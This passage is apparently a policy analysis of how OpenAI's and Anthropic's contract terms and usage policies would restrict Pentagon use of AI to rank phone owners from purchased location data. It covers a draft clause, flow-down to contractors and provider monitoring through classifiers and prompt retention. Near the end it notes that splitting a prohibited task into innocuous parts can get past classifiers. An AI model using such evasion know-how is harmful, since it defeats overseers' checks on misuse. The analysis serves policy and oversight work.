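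An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A Pentagon office outside the intelligence agencies buys a year of app-location data on two million phones in one American city. At the rate Gravy Analytics collected signals, the file would contain about 12 billion, attached to advertising IDs but not names. A contractor condenses the file into a short history of each phone, then uses a language model to rank the owners by how likely they are to attend a protest. The model might give high scores to phones that have been at earlier rallies or in a union hall. At 10 cents per million tokens, reading 10,000 tokens about every phone would cost $2,000. The office wants the list to plan security for a federal building. The contractor has accepted whichever terms are under discussion.

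### The published terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on February 28, the day after Anthropic's deadline expired, includes extracts from a contract for classified work. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". When handling private information in intelligence work, the department must follow the Fourth Amendment, the surveillance statute FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

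After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add two sentences to their contract, which OpenAI published on March 2. The first bars the system, "consistent with applicable laws", from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording when the news broke. The full contract is not public, and definitions elsewhere in it could strengthen or weaken these sentences.

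In July, OpenAI published principles for national security work that define mass domestic surveillance more fully. The principles apply to the existing Pentagon agreement, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Since November 20, the company's public *Usage policies* (2026) have required its approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use.

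The public knows about Anthropic's restriction for the Pentagon mainly from the court's description of it as a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for ordinary customers is much more detailed. It prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements, communications or associations, among other things. The current version, which took effect on November 12, 2026, also lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if the company judges the safeguards adequate.

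### Analyzing records already bought

The US government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not what officials later do with it. When FBI or NSA staff search for Americans in communications already gathered under FISA, the government does not count the search as surveillance. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked whether the Pentagon would apply the same distinction to purchased data under OpenAI's amendment.

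Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, saw a similar problem in the amendment's citation of FISA, whose definition of surveillance does not include analyzing commercial data. He added that a lawyer could read "tracking" and "monitoring" as activities that persist over time. On that reading, an analyst could ask which phones had visited a certain mosque, because a single search of old records would not count as either. The same reading could allow the contractor's ranking, which is also a single search of old records. Laperruque suggested that even if working out where people had been counts as tracking, giving them a social score might not.

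But the amendment covers the "use" of purchased information as well as its procurement, and a language model uses information mainly by analyzing it. If the ban didn't cover analysis, the word "use" would have almost no effect.

Anthropic's public policy removes most of this doubt by prohibiting tracking "through analysis of previously collected data". Cornelißen interprets this in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) as covering someone who searches old logs to track individuals as well as someone who tracks them live. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes only clarify existing rules, but Cornelißen observes that a customer or legal department can more easily hold a company to explicit wording.

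The policy also prohibits building or improving tools for banned surveillance. It would therefore cover a contractor who used Claude only to write the ranking software, while a ban on "using the model for surveillance" might not.

### Private, purchased and anonymous data

The February contract restricted only the handling of "private information". Axios pointed out that this would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data unprotected. The Pentagon's manual classes anything the public can buy as "publicly available", so its lawyers could easily have argued that a broker's file was not private. The March amendment closes this gap by naming commercial data, and the word "including" keeps data from other sources within the ban.

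However, the published extracts do not define "personal or identifiable information", so the office could argue that it has ranked two million codes rather than people. That argument is weak because a location trail can reveal who owns the phone, but a contract can rule it out by stating that a code attached to a device is personal data.

Anthropic exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis" as long as nobody uses it for a prohibited purpose. A count of the phones at a rally would qualify, but a ranking of individual phones would not, because it is not aggregated and calling the IDs anonymous would not change its purpose.

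Anthropic's policy also exempts analysis or tracking that people have agreed to, and gives consumer apps with an opt-in as an example. The phone owners in the invented case pressed "allow" when an app asked for their location. The natural reading is that they agreed to the app's service and not to a prediction of their politics, but the policy does not explicitly require consent to the particular analysis. A drafter should add that requirement, because nearly every record in the location trade was collected after some kind of permission screen.

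Anthropic's policy prohibits customers from combining personal data into profiles for sale without the knowledge and consent of the people profiled, but only "in furtherance of" another prohibited use. A broker that sells general-purpose profiles could claim not to know what its buyers do with them.

### People and numbers

OpenAI's amendment protects "U.S. persons and nationals", and Anthropic's Pentagon restriction protects "Americans". In surveillance law, foreign students, workers on temporary visas and people living in the country illegally are usually not US persons, yet they are among the people ICE is most likely to look for. An advertising ID also does not reveal its owner's citizenship, so the contractor could not reliably sort the two million phones.

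OpenAI's July principles protect more people than its contract does. They cover a government's surveillance of "its own population or other people within its jurisdiction". Anthropic's public policy protects any person anywhere, which is the simplest rule but also affects intelligence work abroad.

The word "mass" is uncertain in a different way. A request covering two million people would count as "mass" under any ordinary definition, but the office could divide the city into neighborhoods, or ask only about the 200 phones recorded at the last rally. "Unconstrained", the word in the February contract and the July principles, is weaker still, because the office has limited its request to one city, one year and one question, and could call each limit a constraint.

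OpenAI's March amendment contains neither word, so on its face it protects even a single American. Anthropic's public policy also sets no minimum number of people. A ban without a minimum also restricts ordinary police work, and Anthropic's policy expressly prohibits monitoring in law enforcement investigations. A drafter who wants to stop only mass surveillance could instead ask whether the agency had a specific reason to investigate each person. A ban using that test would cover a batch of 200 protesters but not a file on one suspect.

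### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Agencies that buy data under Executive Order 12333 generally describe the data on Americans as incidental. Laperruque gave the example of the Muslim prayer app whose location data US Special Operations Command bought. If 1% of the app's 98 million users were American, the military would have obtained the locations of nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thought the March wording was better than the original but said the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally".

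This defense would be weaker in the invented case. The office chose an American city and asked for a ranking of everyone in the file, so it could hardly claim that it included the residents incidentally. It might still claim that it was looking for foreign agitators and had to score everyone to find them.

Without a word like "intentionally", an analyst who uploads the wrong spreadsheet could put the whole department in breach of its contract. But a ban limited to intentional surveillance doesn't cover accidental collection, which was part of Anthropic's objection to this use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic warned during the negotiations that the model might gather more information about US persons than its user intended. A drafter could hold the customer responsible for what it knew or should have known, and excuse mistakes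 that it promptly corrects.

### "Consistent with applicable laws"

This phrase could mean that the parties regard their ban as compatible with the Fourth Amendment and the statutes they list. It could also limit the ban to surveillance that those laws prohibit. Agencies treat buying data as lawful, so under the second reading the ban would permit the ranking.

Laperruque warned that the legal authorities cited in OpenAI's contract have rarely prevented large surveillance programs. One of them, Executive Order 12333, has been the basis for programs that collected data on millions of people. Carson questioned the phrase "the Department understands". The parties could have written that the limitation prohibits tracking, and a lawyer for the department could argue that they chose the weaker wording deliberately.

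OpenAI published its main answers to such doubts with the February text. It said the Pentagon had made clear that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract explicitly excluded it from lawful use. OpenAI also maintained that the contract held the department to the surveillance laws and policies in force at the time, so later changes could not loosen the limits. It also relied on technical controls and its own security-cleared staff.

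The first answer does little about purchased data, because it lets the Pentagon treat any analysis it considers legal as something other than mass surveillance. The published sentences on surveillance also do not specify a date at which the law is frozen, although the extract on autonomous weapons cites a dated directive. Freezing the law would still preserve the gap that lets agencies buy data.

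The amendment itself gives OpenAI a better argument. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a contract some effect. If the ban covered only what the law already forbids, the reference to commercially acquired information would add very little, because hardly any law forbids buying it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote publicly that the company wanted to make the protection especially clear for this kind of data, Axios reported. But a Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The department could therefore argue that it had never agreed to give up anything lawful.

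The amendment is much better than the February text, and on its most natural reading it forbids the ranking. But adding a short phrase such as "even where the law would permit it" would have made that reading much harder to dispute.

The word "unauthorized" in the July principles raises the same question, because the office could call the ranking authorized if its own lawyers had approved it. OpenAI's public policy avoids this problem by prohibiting customers from profiling people's private or sensitive information "without their authorization", which most naturally means authorization from the people whose information it is.

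### Ranking two million phone owners

| Terms | Do they forbid the ranking? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, February 28 | Probably not | It allows lawful uses and restricts only "unconstrained" monitoring of "private" information |
| OpenAI's amendment, March 2 | Unclear, but probably yes | It covers the "use" of purchased data, but "consistent with applicable laws" may limit it |
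| OpenAI's principles, July | Unclear | They cover analysis if it is "unauthorized or unconstrained" |
| OpenAI's public policy, November | Yes, unless OpenAI approves the use | It restricts profiling and requires approval for national security work |
| Anthropic's Pentagon restriction | Unclear | Two million people is "mass", but no public text defines "surveillance" |
| Anthropic's public policy on tracking | Yes | It covers location, associations and previously collected data |
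| Anthropic's public policy on scoring | Probably | It prohibits rating people's social behavior without notice or consent |
| Anthropic's power to tailor government terms | They could permit it | Anthropic may agree to looser restrictions |

The clearest bans apply to ordinary customers, but the Pentagon has negotiated its own terms. Under either company's public policy, a city police department would be more restricted in ranking protesters than a military office would be under the February contract.

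Some of the answers would change if the details were slightly different. If the office described the ranking as intelligence work, the February contract would require it to follow department directives that call for a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and it isn't obvious that a local protest provides one. If the office gave the list to police, the contract's limit on domestic law enforcement would apply. That limit allows anything permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, an 1878 law restricting the use of the military as police, and by other applicable law. If officials used the list to punish people for protesting, they would clearly violate OpenAI's principles, which prohibit retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights.

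A ban's coverage also depends on who buys the data. OpenAI announced in March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. This should exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, a known buyer of phone location data. Laperruque considered the exclusion meaningful but asked whether an intelligence agency could have another Pentagon office run the task, or gain access through a joint task force. The exclusion is not in the two sentences OpenAI published, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers either case.

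### A draft clause

The following clause is an illustration and would need a lawyer's review before anyone used it.

> 1. The Customer will not use the Model to identify, locate, profile, score or rank people in a bulk dataset, or to build a tool that does so. The Customer will not request or accept such results from anyone else who uses the Model.
> 2. A bulk dataset is a collection of personal data that includes people in the United States, or US persons elsewhere, whom the Customer has no specific, recorded reason to investigate.
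> 3. Personal data includes data tied to a device. This clause applies whether the Customer bought the data, received it or already held it, and whether or not the public can obtain it.
> 4. This clause applies to single queries and to uses the law permits. It does not cover data about people who have agreed to the specific use.
> 5. The Customer breaches this clause if it knew or should have known that the dataset included people described in item 2. An accidental use is not a breach if the Customer stops and deletes the results within three days of discovering it.
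> 6. The Customer may (a) process its own accounts and applications, including to check for fraud, using data about the account or application; (b) look for a named person who is missing or in immediate danger; (c) search for a person named in a court order; and (d) search for a named foreign target outside the United States, without profiling anyone this clause protects.

The contractor's ranking would breach paragraph 1. The office could still have the model count the phones at earlier rallies and estimate the size of the next one, which is most of what it needs to plan security.

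| Wording | Gap it closes | Legitimate work it might block |
|---|---|---|
| "identify, locate, profile, score or rank" | A definition of surveillance that covers only collection | Summarizing news archives about public figures |
| "build a tool that does so" | Using the model to write software that then runs without it | Writing general search software for an investigative unit |
| "request or accept such results" | A contractor or partner agency doing the analysis | Receiving an urgent warning from another agency |
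| "people in the United States" | Visa holders and others who are not US persons | Watching for foreign spies in Washington |
| "no specific, recorded reason to investigate" | Splitting a mass search into small batches | Looking for an unknown suspect among phones near a crime |
| "tied to a device" | Treating advertising IDs as anonymous | Traffic studies that follow individual phones |
| "bought the data, received it or already held it" | Broker data, gifts from other agencies and old files | Checking what a broker's file reveals about the agency's own staff |
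| "even where the law permits the use" | "Consistent with applicable laws" | Lawful programs that the exceptions overlook |
| "agreed to the specific use" | Reliance on an app's permission screen | Research for which nobody can contact the people again |
| "knew or should have known" | "Intentionally" and "deliberate" | Work on foreign datasets that may include a few Americans |

Fraud checks need an exception because a bank screens many customers it has no reason to suspect. Anthropic treats fraud and money-laundering checks on a financial account as something the customer has agreed to. The draft limits the exception to data about the account or application. Otherwise, an agency could buy location data on everyone who receives a public benefit and call the analysis a fraud check.

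The exception requires only a name and a real emergency, because a missing person cannot consent and a search may have to begin before anyone can reach a judge. It would not let police profile everyone who had been near the person's last known location, even though they might reasonably want to in a kidnapping. To do that, they would need a court order naming those people or a specific reason to investigate them.

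Foreign intelligence is the hardest exception to write. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including to combat human trafficking, expose covert influence campaigns and give early warning of military activity. Paragraph 6(d) would allow some of this work, but only when the agency already had a named target. It would stop an officer from searching a city's phones for an unknown spy who keeps returning to a military base.

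A provider could approve such searches one at a time, as OpenAI's public policy provides for certain uses, but that can be hard to reconcile with military operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael recalled in a court declaration that Anthropic offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if the department called the company in real time. He had earlier described this as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain", though the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restrictions beyond its usage policies. A drafter who wants to permit the search for the spy should define it in the contract and require approval from a judge or another body outside the agency, so that officers don't have to call the provider during an operation.

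## Binding resellers, contractors and brokers to the ban

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, however well a provider words its ban. Suppose again that a contractor uses an integrator's system to list the people who regularly visit a certain mosque. The integrator has put the ban into its sales contracts, as the provider required. The contractor breaks its contract with the integrator by running the analysis, so the integrator can cut it off. The provider has no contract with the contractor, so it can usually act only against the integrator, and only if the integrator has broken its own contract with the provider.

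The ban stops at the first company that leaves it out of a contract. It can also stop at a buyer, like the agency in this example, that receives only a report and has not promised to refuse such work. A data broker that doesn't use the model is outside the chain and buys nothing from the provider, so the provider can restrict only what its own customers do with the broker's data.

### Passing the ban on

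The basic tool is a flow-down clause, a contract term that each company must pass on to the next. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for other federal agencies, spent much of 2026 trying to write one for AI. Its clause protects government data and passes from the agency through the prime contractor to the companies that supply the model, the opposite direction from a provider's ban. But the dispute over it showed how little a company in the middle of the chain can promise about the others.

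GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and made the prime contractor responsible for every "Service Provider", meaning anyone who "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system", even a company that was not a subcontractor. In June, GSA asked for comments on a new version, which divided suppliers into four roles, including developer and integrator, and gave each role its own flow-down clause.

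Contractors still objected. *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from the contractors' association CGP, said that most of them only integrate or use a model and cannot stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* noted that a contractor might have to ensure the compliance of an AI company with which it had no direct contract. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who typically never deal with the people who download their models.

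The final version dropped the four roles. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it applies only to subcontractors that handle government data, and that the prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must also report material violations within 72 hours and prove its compliance through subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks.

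A provider could copy these duties into its own contracts. But if the federal government settled for best efforts and attestations, a provider will probably not get firmer promises from an integrator it depends on for sales, because the integrator would have to renegotiate its contracts and might lose customers. The person who signs an attestation also may not know what happens further down the chain, a weakness shared by the questionnaires Gravy Analytics sent its suppliers.

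The draft clause in the previous section could gain a seventh paragraph:

> 7. The Customer will put paragraphs 1 to 6 into every contract under which anyone else uses the Model or receives its results about identifiable people, and require each later buyer to do the same. The Customer will tell the Provider who these buyers are and suspend any buyer it knows has breached those paragraphs.

The words "or receives its results" extend the ban to an agency that buys only a report. Even if an integrator agrees to this, its agency customers may refuse to sign, or it may not be allowed to name a classified customer.

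### Asking who will use the model

Arms exports follow stricter rules. Before the State Department licenses the export of significant military equipment, the foreign recipient and the end user must sign a certificate called the DSP-83. They promise not to resell the equipment or move it to another country without the department's written approval. US officials check on some exports through a program called Blue Lantern.

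An AI provider could ask the contractor and the agency receiving the results to sign a similar certificate naming the task and the data sources. This would give the provider a written promise from the agency itself, but every sale would have to wait for the signatures, and an agency may be unable to describe a classified task. The larger problem is that the State Department can respond to a false certificate by blocking later exports or seeking a prosecution, while a provider can do neither. The US government, which enforces the promise in arms exports, would be the end user making it here.

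A provider can also require its approval for each government deployment, as OpenAI's public policy does for national security and intelligence uses. This requires staff who understand the work, and officials may resent having to ask, as Michael did. The provider also approves only what the applicant describes, so if an agency gets approval to summarize foreign news and adds a feed of phone locations a year later, the provider may never find out. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring a new application for each new source of personal data.

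Reports and scores need a different rule, a ban on reselling outputs. The Fair Credit Reporting Act offers a close parallel. Under the Act, a company that buys a consumer's credit report for resale must tell the credit bureau who the end user is and what permitted purpose the report will serve. But if a federal agency will use the report to decide on a security clearance and certifies in writing that it needs secrecy, the reseller must not identify the agency.

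A provider would have to bind resellers, contractors and brokers by contract, without a statute behind it. A ban on reselling all outputs would be far too broad, because many businesses sell work that a model helped them write, so the contract should restrict only the resale of results about identifiable people. Even that restriction would be hard to enforce, because a list of names and addresses usually carries no trace of the model that produced it.

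### Owners, auditors and copies

Ownership tests can stop a company from avoiding a restriction through an affiliate. If Gravy Analytics had signed a ban only for itself, the ban might not have bound Venntel, its subsidiary that sold to the public sector. GSA used an ownership test for a different purpose, to keep foreign-controlled AI out of federal contracts. Its March draft prohibited all AI components that non-US entities made or controlled. By June, GSA asked contractors only to "maximize" their use of models from US companies free of foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

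A surveillance ban could cover every company under the same ownership as the customer and require notice when ownership changes, as it did when a private equity deal combined Cobwebs with Penlink. But tracing owners through layers of holding companies takes time. An ownership rule also wouldn't cover the most likely way around the ban, because a contractor that analyzes phone data for ICE doesn't normally share an owner with ICE.

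GSA's final clause gives audit rights to the government, which may run automated tests of a model for bias, safety and other factors and may suspend its use at any time. Providers have less ability to check on the government. The March draft let people review government data only when this was strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. Under the final clause, service providers such as hosting and technical support companies get access only "to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Searching for breaches of a provider's own usage policy might not qualify.

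Usage records could also be unavailable. The final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. A log showing that one office had submitted two million location histories would seem to qualify. Even if an agency agreed to an audit, the provider might have to pay for auditors with security clearances, and an auditor who examined a sample of queries could miss the one query that covered a whole city.

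A behavioral license attaches use restrictions to the model itself. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under such a license in 2022. The forbidden uses include generating information for law enforcement or immigration processes, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a model derived from it must impose the same restrictions as enforceable terms. Derived models include those trained to imitate BLOOM through its outputs, so a contractor can't avoid the restrictions by training an imitation.

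Developers who combine models under such licenses have to reconcile several lists of forbidden uses. Some avoid these models because the licenses don't meet the usual definition of open source. The main weakness, common to open-weight models, is that the model's developer normally cannot see what anyone does with a copy. Government ownership could also be hard to reconcile with a license that follows the model into derived versions. GSA's March draft would have given the government ownership of any version of a model fine-tuned for it, leaving the provider with the base model.

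### Pressure from the Pentagon

The Pentagon can pass its own terms down the same chain, and it has more leverage than most providers. In his January AI strategy memorandum, Hegseth instructed the department to require "any lawful use" in every contract "through which AI services are procured", which would include a contract with an integrator. It is less clear whether the instruction covers a contract for intelligence reports that the contractor happens to prepare with AI.

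The term the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic removed some of that doubt by extending the permission to contractors and subcontractors. If Anthropic had accepted the term, it would have given up its ban for firms it had never dealt with. Those firms might also have tried to rely on the permission when working for other clients, unless the contract limited it to Pentagon work.

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief technology officer saw no need for further restrictions because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security also reported that AI companies other than Anthropic mostly accepted this position. The announced wording does not show whether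 other companies obtained exceptions like the one OpenAI negotiated in March.

Some of the eight companies also host models that other companies developed. A host's agreement with the Pentagon doesn't by itself cancel a developer's usage policy, because a company cannot license more rights than it has. But the host could still promise the Pentagon a use that the developer forbids.

A provider that refuses the term can lose much more than one contract. On February 27, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later ruled that such a boycott exceeded his legal authority. But in September the appeals court in Washington upheld an exclusion under a different statute, which still reaches well beyond Anthropic's own contracts.

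That exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). It takes effect through mandatory clauses in nearly all government contracts. According to the brief, the associations' members had to redesign government products to keep their Pentagon contracts. An integrator that has had to do this has a good reason to choose a supplier without restrictions next time.

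The statute defines a supply-chain risk partly as a danger that someone will "manipulate" a system, and two of the three appeals court judges held that this requires no bad intent. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they found the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorized. In dissent, Judge Henderson warned that a contractor would now count as a risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department found unreasonable. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, quoted this warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If Henderson is right about the majority's reading, being able to enforce a ban increases a provider's legal risk.

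The ruling may not last. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case.

### What purchasing rules do to a provider's terms

Under federal purchasing rules, agencies have traditionally bought commercial software on the license terms sellers offer the public, as long as those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. GSA's standing contracts typically include such licenses, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

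If a license term conflicts with federal law, the government can disregard that term and keep the rest of the license. A common example is an unlimited promise to cover the seller's legal losses, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. A surveillance ban doesn't create such a conflict, because a law that permits an agency to analyze purchased records doesn't require it to do so. An agency that dislikes the ban therefore has to buy elsewhere or negotiate a contract that overrides it.

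GSA's March draft would have overridden an AI provider's restrictions on use. It gave the government a license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", prohibited the system from refusing an analysis because of the provider's "discretionary policies", and took priority over conflicting commercial terms. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, most AI vendors impose standard terms that customers cannot negotiate. A contractor could therefore have been required to give an agency an analysis that its own supplier prohibited.

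The June draft dropped the broad license and limited the government to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring. The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", which lets GSA apply it before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a November update of its standing contracts, and the public will be able to comment during the later rulemaking.

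The final clause still takes priority over conflicting usage policies and terms of service. Neither Will nor Wiley mentions a return of the "any lawful Government purpose" license. If the June limit remains, the clause would override a provider's ban mainly where the contract itself calls for the forbidden work, such as an order to analyze commercial location data. A provider could protect its ban by having the agency write it into the contract's description of permitted work.

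GSA also exempted AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. In the mosque example, a contractor that bought the location data itself and ran the model on its own systems would probably fall under this exemption. The provider's usage policy would then still apply in full to that contractor.

Anthropic still sells to other federal agencies despite its exclusion from Pentagon systems. In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement with the company to offer agencies a 40% discount with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The uses Anthropic can forbid those agencies depend on whether their contracts include GSA's clause and on any exceptions the company has granted.

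### Which tools survive an "any lawful use" term

The answer depends on whether the provider accepted the term without exceptions. If only the integrator accepted it, the provider's ban still binds the integrator, which may be unable to keep both promises.

| Tool | If the provider accepted the term | If only the integrator accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clause | Fails, because there is no ban on lawful uses left to pass on | Binds the integrator, but the agency may never have agreed to it |
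| End-use certificate | Survives only as a record of who uses the model and why | Works if the agency signs it |
| Approval of each deployment | Fails for lawful uses | Works if the integrator must ask before each sale |
| Ban on reselling outputs | Fails for the agency and any contractors the term covers | Binds the integrator, but the agency may own the outputs |
| Ownership test | Survives if it restricts only who may buy the model | Survives |
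| Audit rights | Can still uncover unlawful uses | Survive if the agency admits the auditors |
| Behavioral license | Fails if the term replaces the license | Survives on paper, but the developer cannot see the copies |

A provider that accepts an "any lawful use" term can still narrow it. The contract could limit the permission to one department and to work done under that contract, so that a contractor could not rely on it when working for ICE. It could also exclude purchased data, which would give the other tools a restriction to enforce. The provider should also require its integrators to disclose any such term before they supply the model to an agency. Otherwise, an integrator might not notice that it had made conflicting promises until the agency asked for the forbidden analysis.

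## Detecting a prohibited use further down the chain

A provider can enforce its ban against an integrator or contractor only if it learns of a violation. Anthropic had almost no way to detect violations in the Pentagon's use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that Anthropic could see neither the department's prompts nor Claude Gov's risk scores, so the ban depended on the contract alone.

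Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could see, because the Pentagon had suggested that the company might keep a hidden way into the model and disable it during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model at all, which means it can neither sabotage the model nor supervise its use.

Claude may still refuse a request on a closed network, because some restrictions are trained into it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. But Anthropic cannot see these refusals when they happen on a closed network. It might learn a little from the tests that the Pentagon and the cloud hosts run on each new model before approving it, since the test prompts mimic real work. However, Anthropic does not supervise those tests and receives only the feedback that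 the testers choose to share.

### OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI designed its classified deployment differently. According to the agreement it announced in February 2026, the Pentagon reaches its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the filters and monitors around the model. These include classifiers, programs that label a prompt or an answer as acceptable or suspicious. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* criticizes the company's legal arguments but describes this control over the system as possibly its strongest argument.

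Suppose a contractor logged into the Pentagon's system and had an AI model rank phone owners by how likely they were to attend a protest. If the model were OpenAI's and the company's design works as described, its classifiers would process the contractor's prompts like anyone else's. Anthropic would learn nothing about the same request made to Claude Gov. OpenAI would also learn nothing if the contractor used another company's model and delivered only a report.

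Outsiders cannot check much of this. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many cleared staff there are, which prompts they may read, or whether they may report a suspicion to colleagues without clearances. The Intercept (2026) told its readers not to expect any proof. An OpenAI researcher, giving a personal view in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), was more hopeful but thought the real test would be the safeguards and monitoring, not the wording of the contract. The researcher expected that work to be difficult because the uses would be unfamiliar, clearance rules would apply, and secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect.

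"Verify" also seems too strong a word. An alarm can reveal a breach, but the lack of an alarm can mean either that nobody broke the rule or that the classifier missed a breach.

### Records without a source

In the hypothetical case used earlier to compare the companies' terms, a contractor condensed a year of purchased location data into a short history of each phone. For each phone, a classifier would receive a code followed by a list of places and times. It could probably recognize these as someone's movements, and the coordinates would place them in an American city. It could not determine whether the records came from a broker, a court order or volunteers in a traffic study, or whether the phone's owner was a US person.

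OpenAI's March amendment refers to "commercially acquired" information about US persons and nationals, but a classifier enforcing it would lack information about whether the data was bought and whether the people in it are US persons or nationals. Cleared staff could ask where the data came from, but only if they were already suspicious. They would also depend on an honest answer from the contractor, who may have received the file from a reseller and not know its origin either.

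The purpose of a request can be just as hard to see. The researcher on Windows on Theory imagines a tax agency staffed by AI models. Even a well-behaved model told to audit someone could not detect that an official had picked that person for political reasons, whereas a human employee may work it out after going home and reading the news.

Classifiers are therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on activity they can detect in a prompt, such as ranking a large number of people, than a ban on data from a particular kind of seller. It helps that the draft clause above applies regardless of the data's source, but the clause also depends on whether the customer has a recorded reason to investigate each person, which a prompt does not normally include. A provider could require a case number with each batch of records, which an auditor could later check against the agency's files. Without that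 check, users could type anything, as police did in Flock's search logs.

Any classifier will also find a prohibited task harder to recognize if someone has split it into parts that look innocuous on their own.

### Who keeps the prompts

To notice a pattern across many prompts, someone has to keep a record of them. Many businesses have arranged for "zero data retention", under which the provider's systems analyze each prompt and then discard it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and outputs from its most capable models be kept for 30 days on every platform that offers those models, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the company's reasons, which include catching misuse spread over several requests and reducing false alarms.

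The rule did not change the terms for less capable models, so it probably doesn't cover a small, cheap model like Claude Haiku, which could read a file on every American adult for a few hundred thousand dollars. Anthropic wrote the rule with dangers like hacking in mind, where the strongest models matter most, but bulk surveillance may not need a strong model.

The provider also may not hold the record. Businesses run other companies' models through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, whose terms can vary by region, AWS retains all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it retains only the flagged traffic. It does not share the retained prompts and outputs with the companies that made the models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input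 and output data with model providers* adds that those companies cannot access the accounts in which their models run.

AWS looks for violations of the model providers' policies as well as its own. It may ask a customer to explain a suspicious use, and may suspend a customer that does not answer. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rely on AWS to notice a breach on Bedrock, and AWS has its own business with the government to protect.

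After business customers objected, Anthropic later relaxed its rule and now lets them keep prompts and responses on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reported in November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic's systems still monitor the stored data, according to The Stack, and OpenAI has introduced a similar policy. But when Anthropic's systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

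Sending alerts to the customer helps a bank catch a rogue employee, but it works poorly for enforcing a surveillance ban, because a contractor whose management had ordered the forbidden analysis would receive the alert about itself. A provider could require customers who do government work to share the number of alerts with it, but not the prompts that triggered them.

### Checks that reveal less than the prompts

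An agency will rarely let a provider read its prompts, so the useful tools are those that reveal something less.

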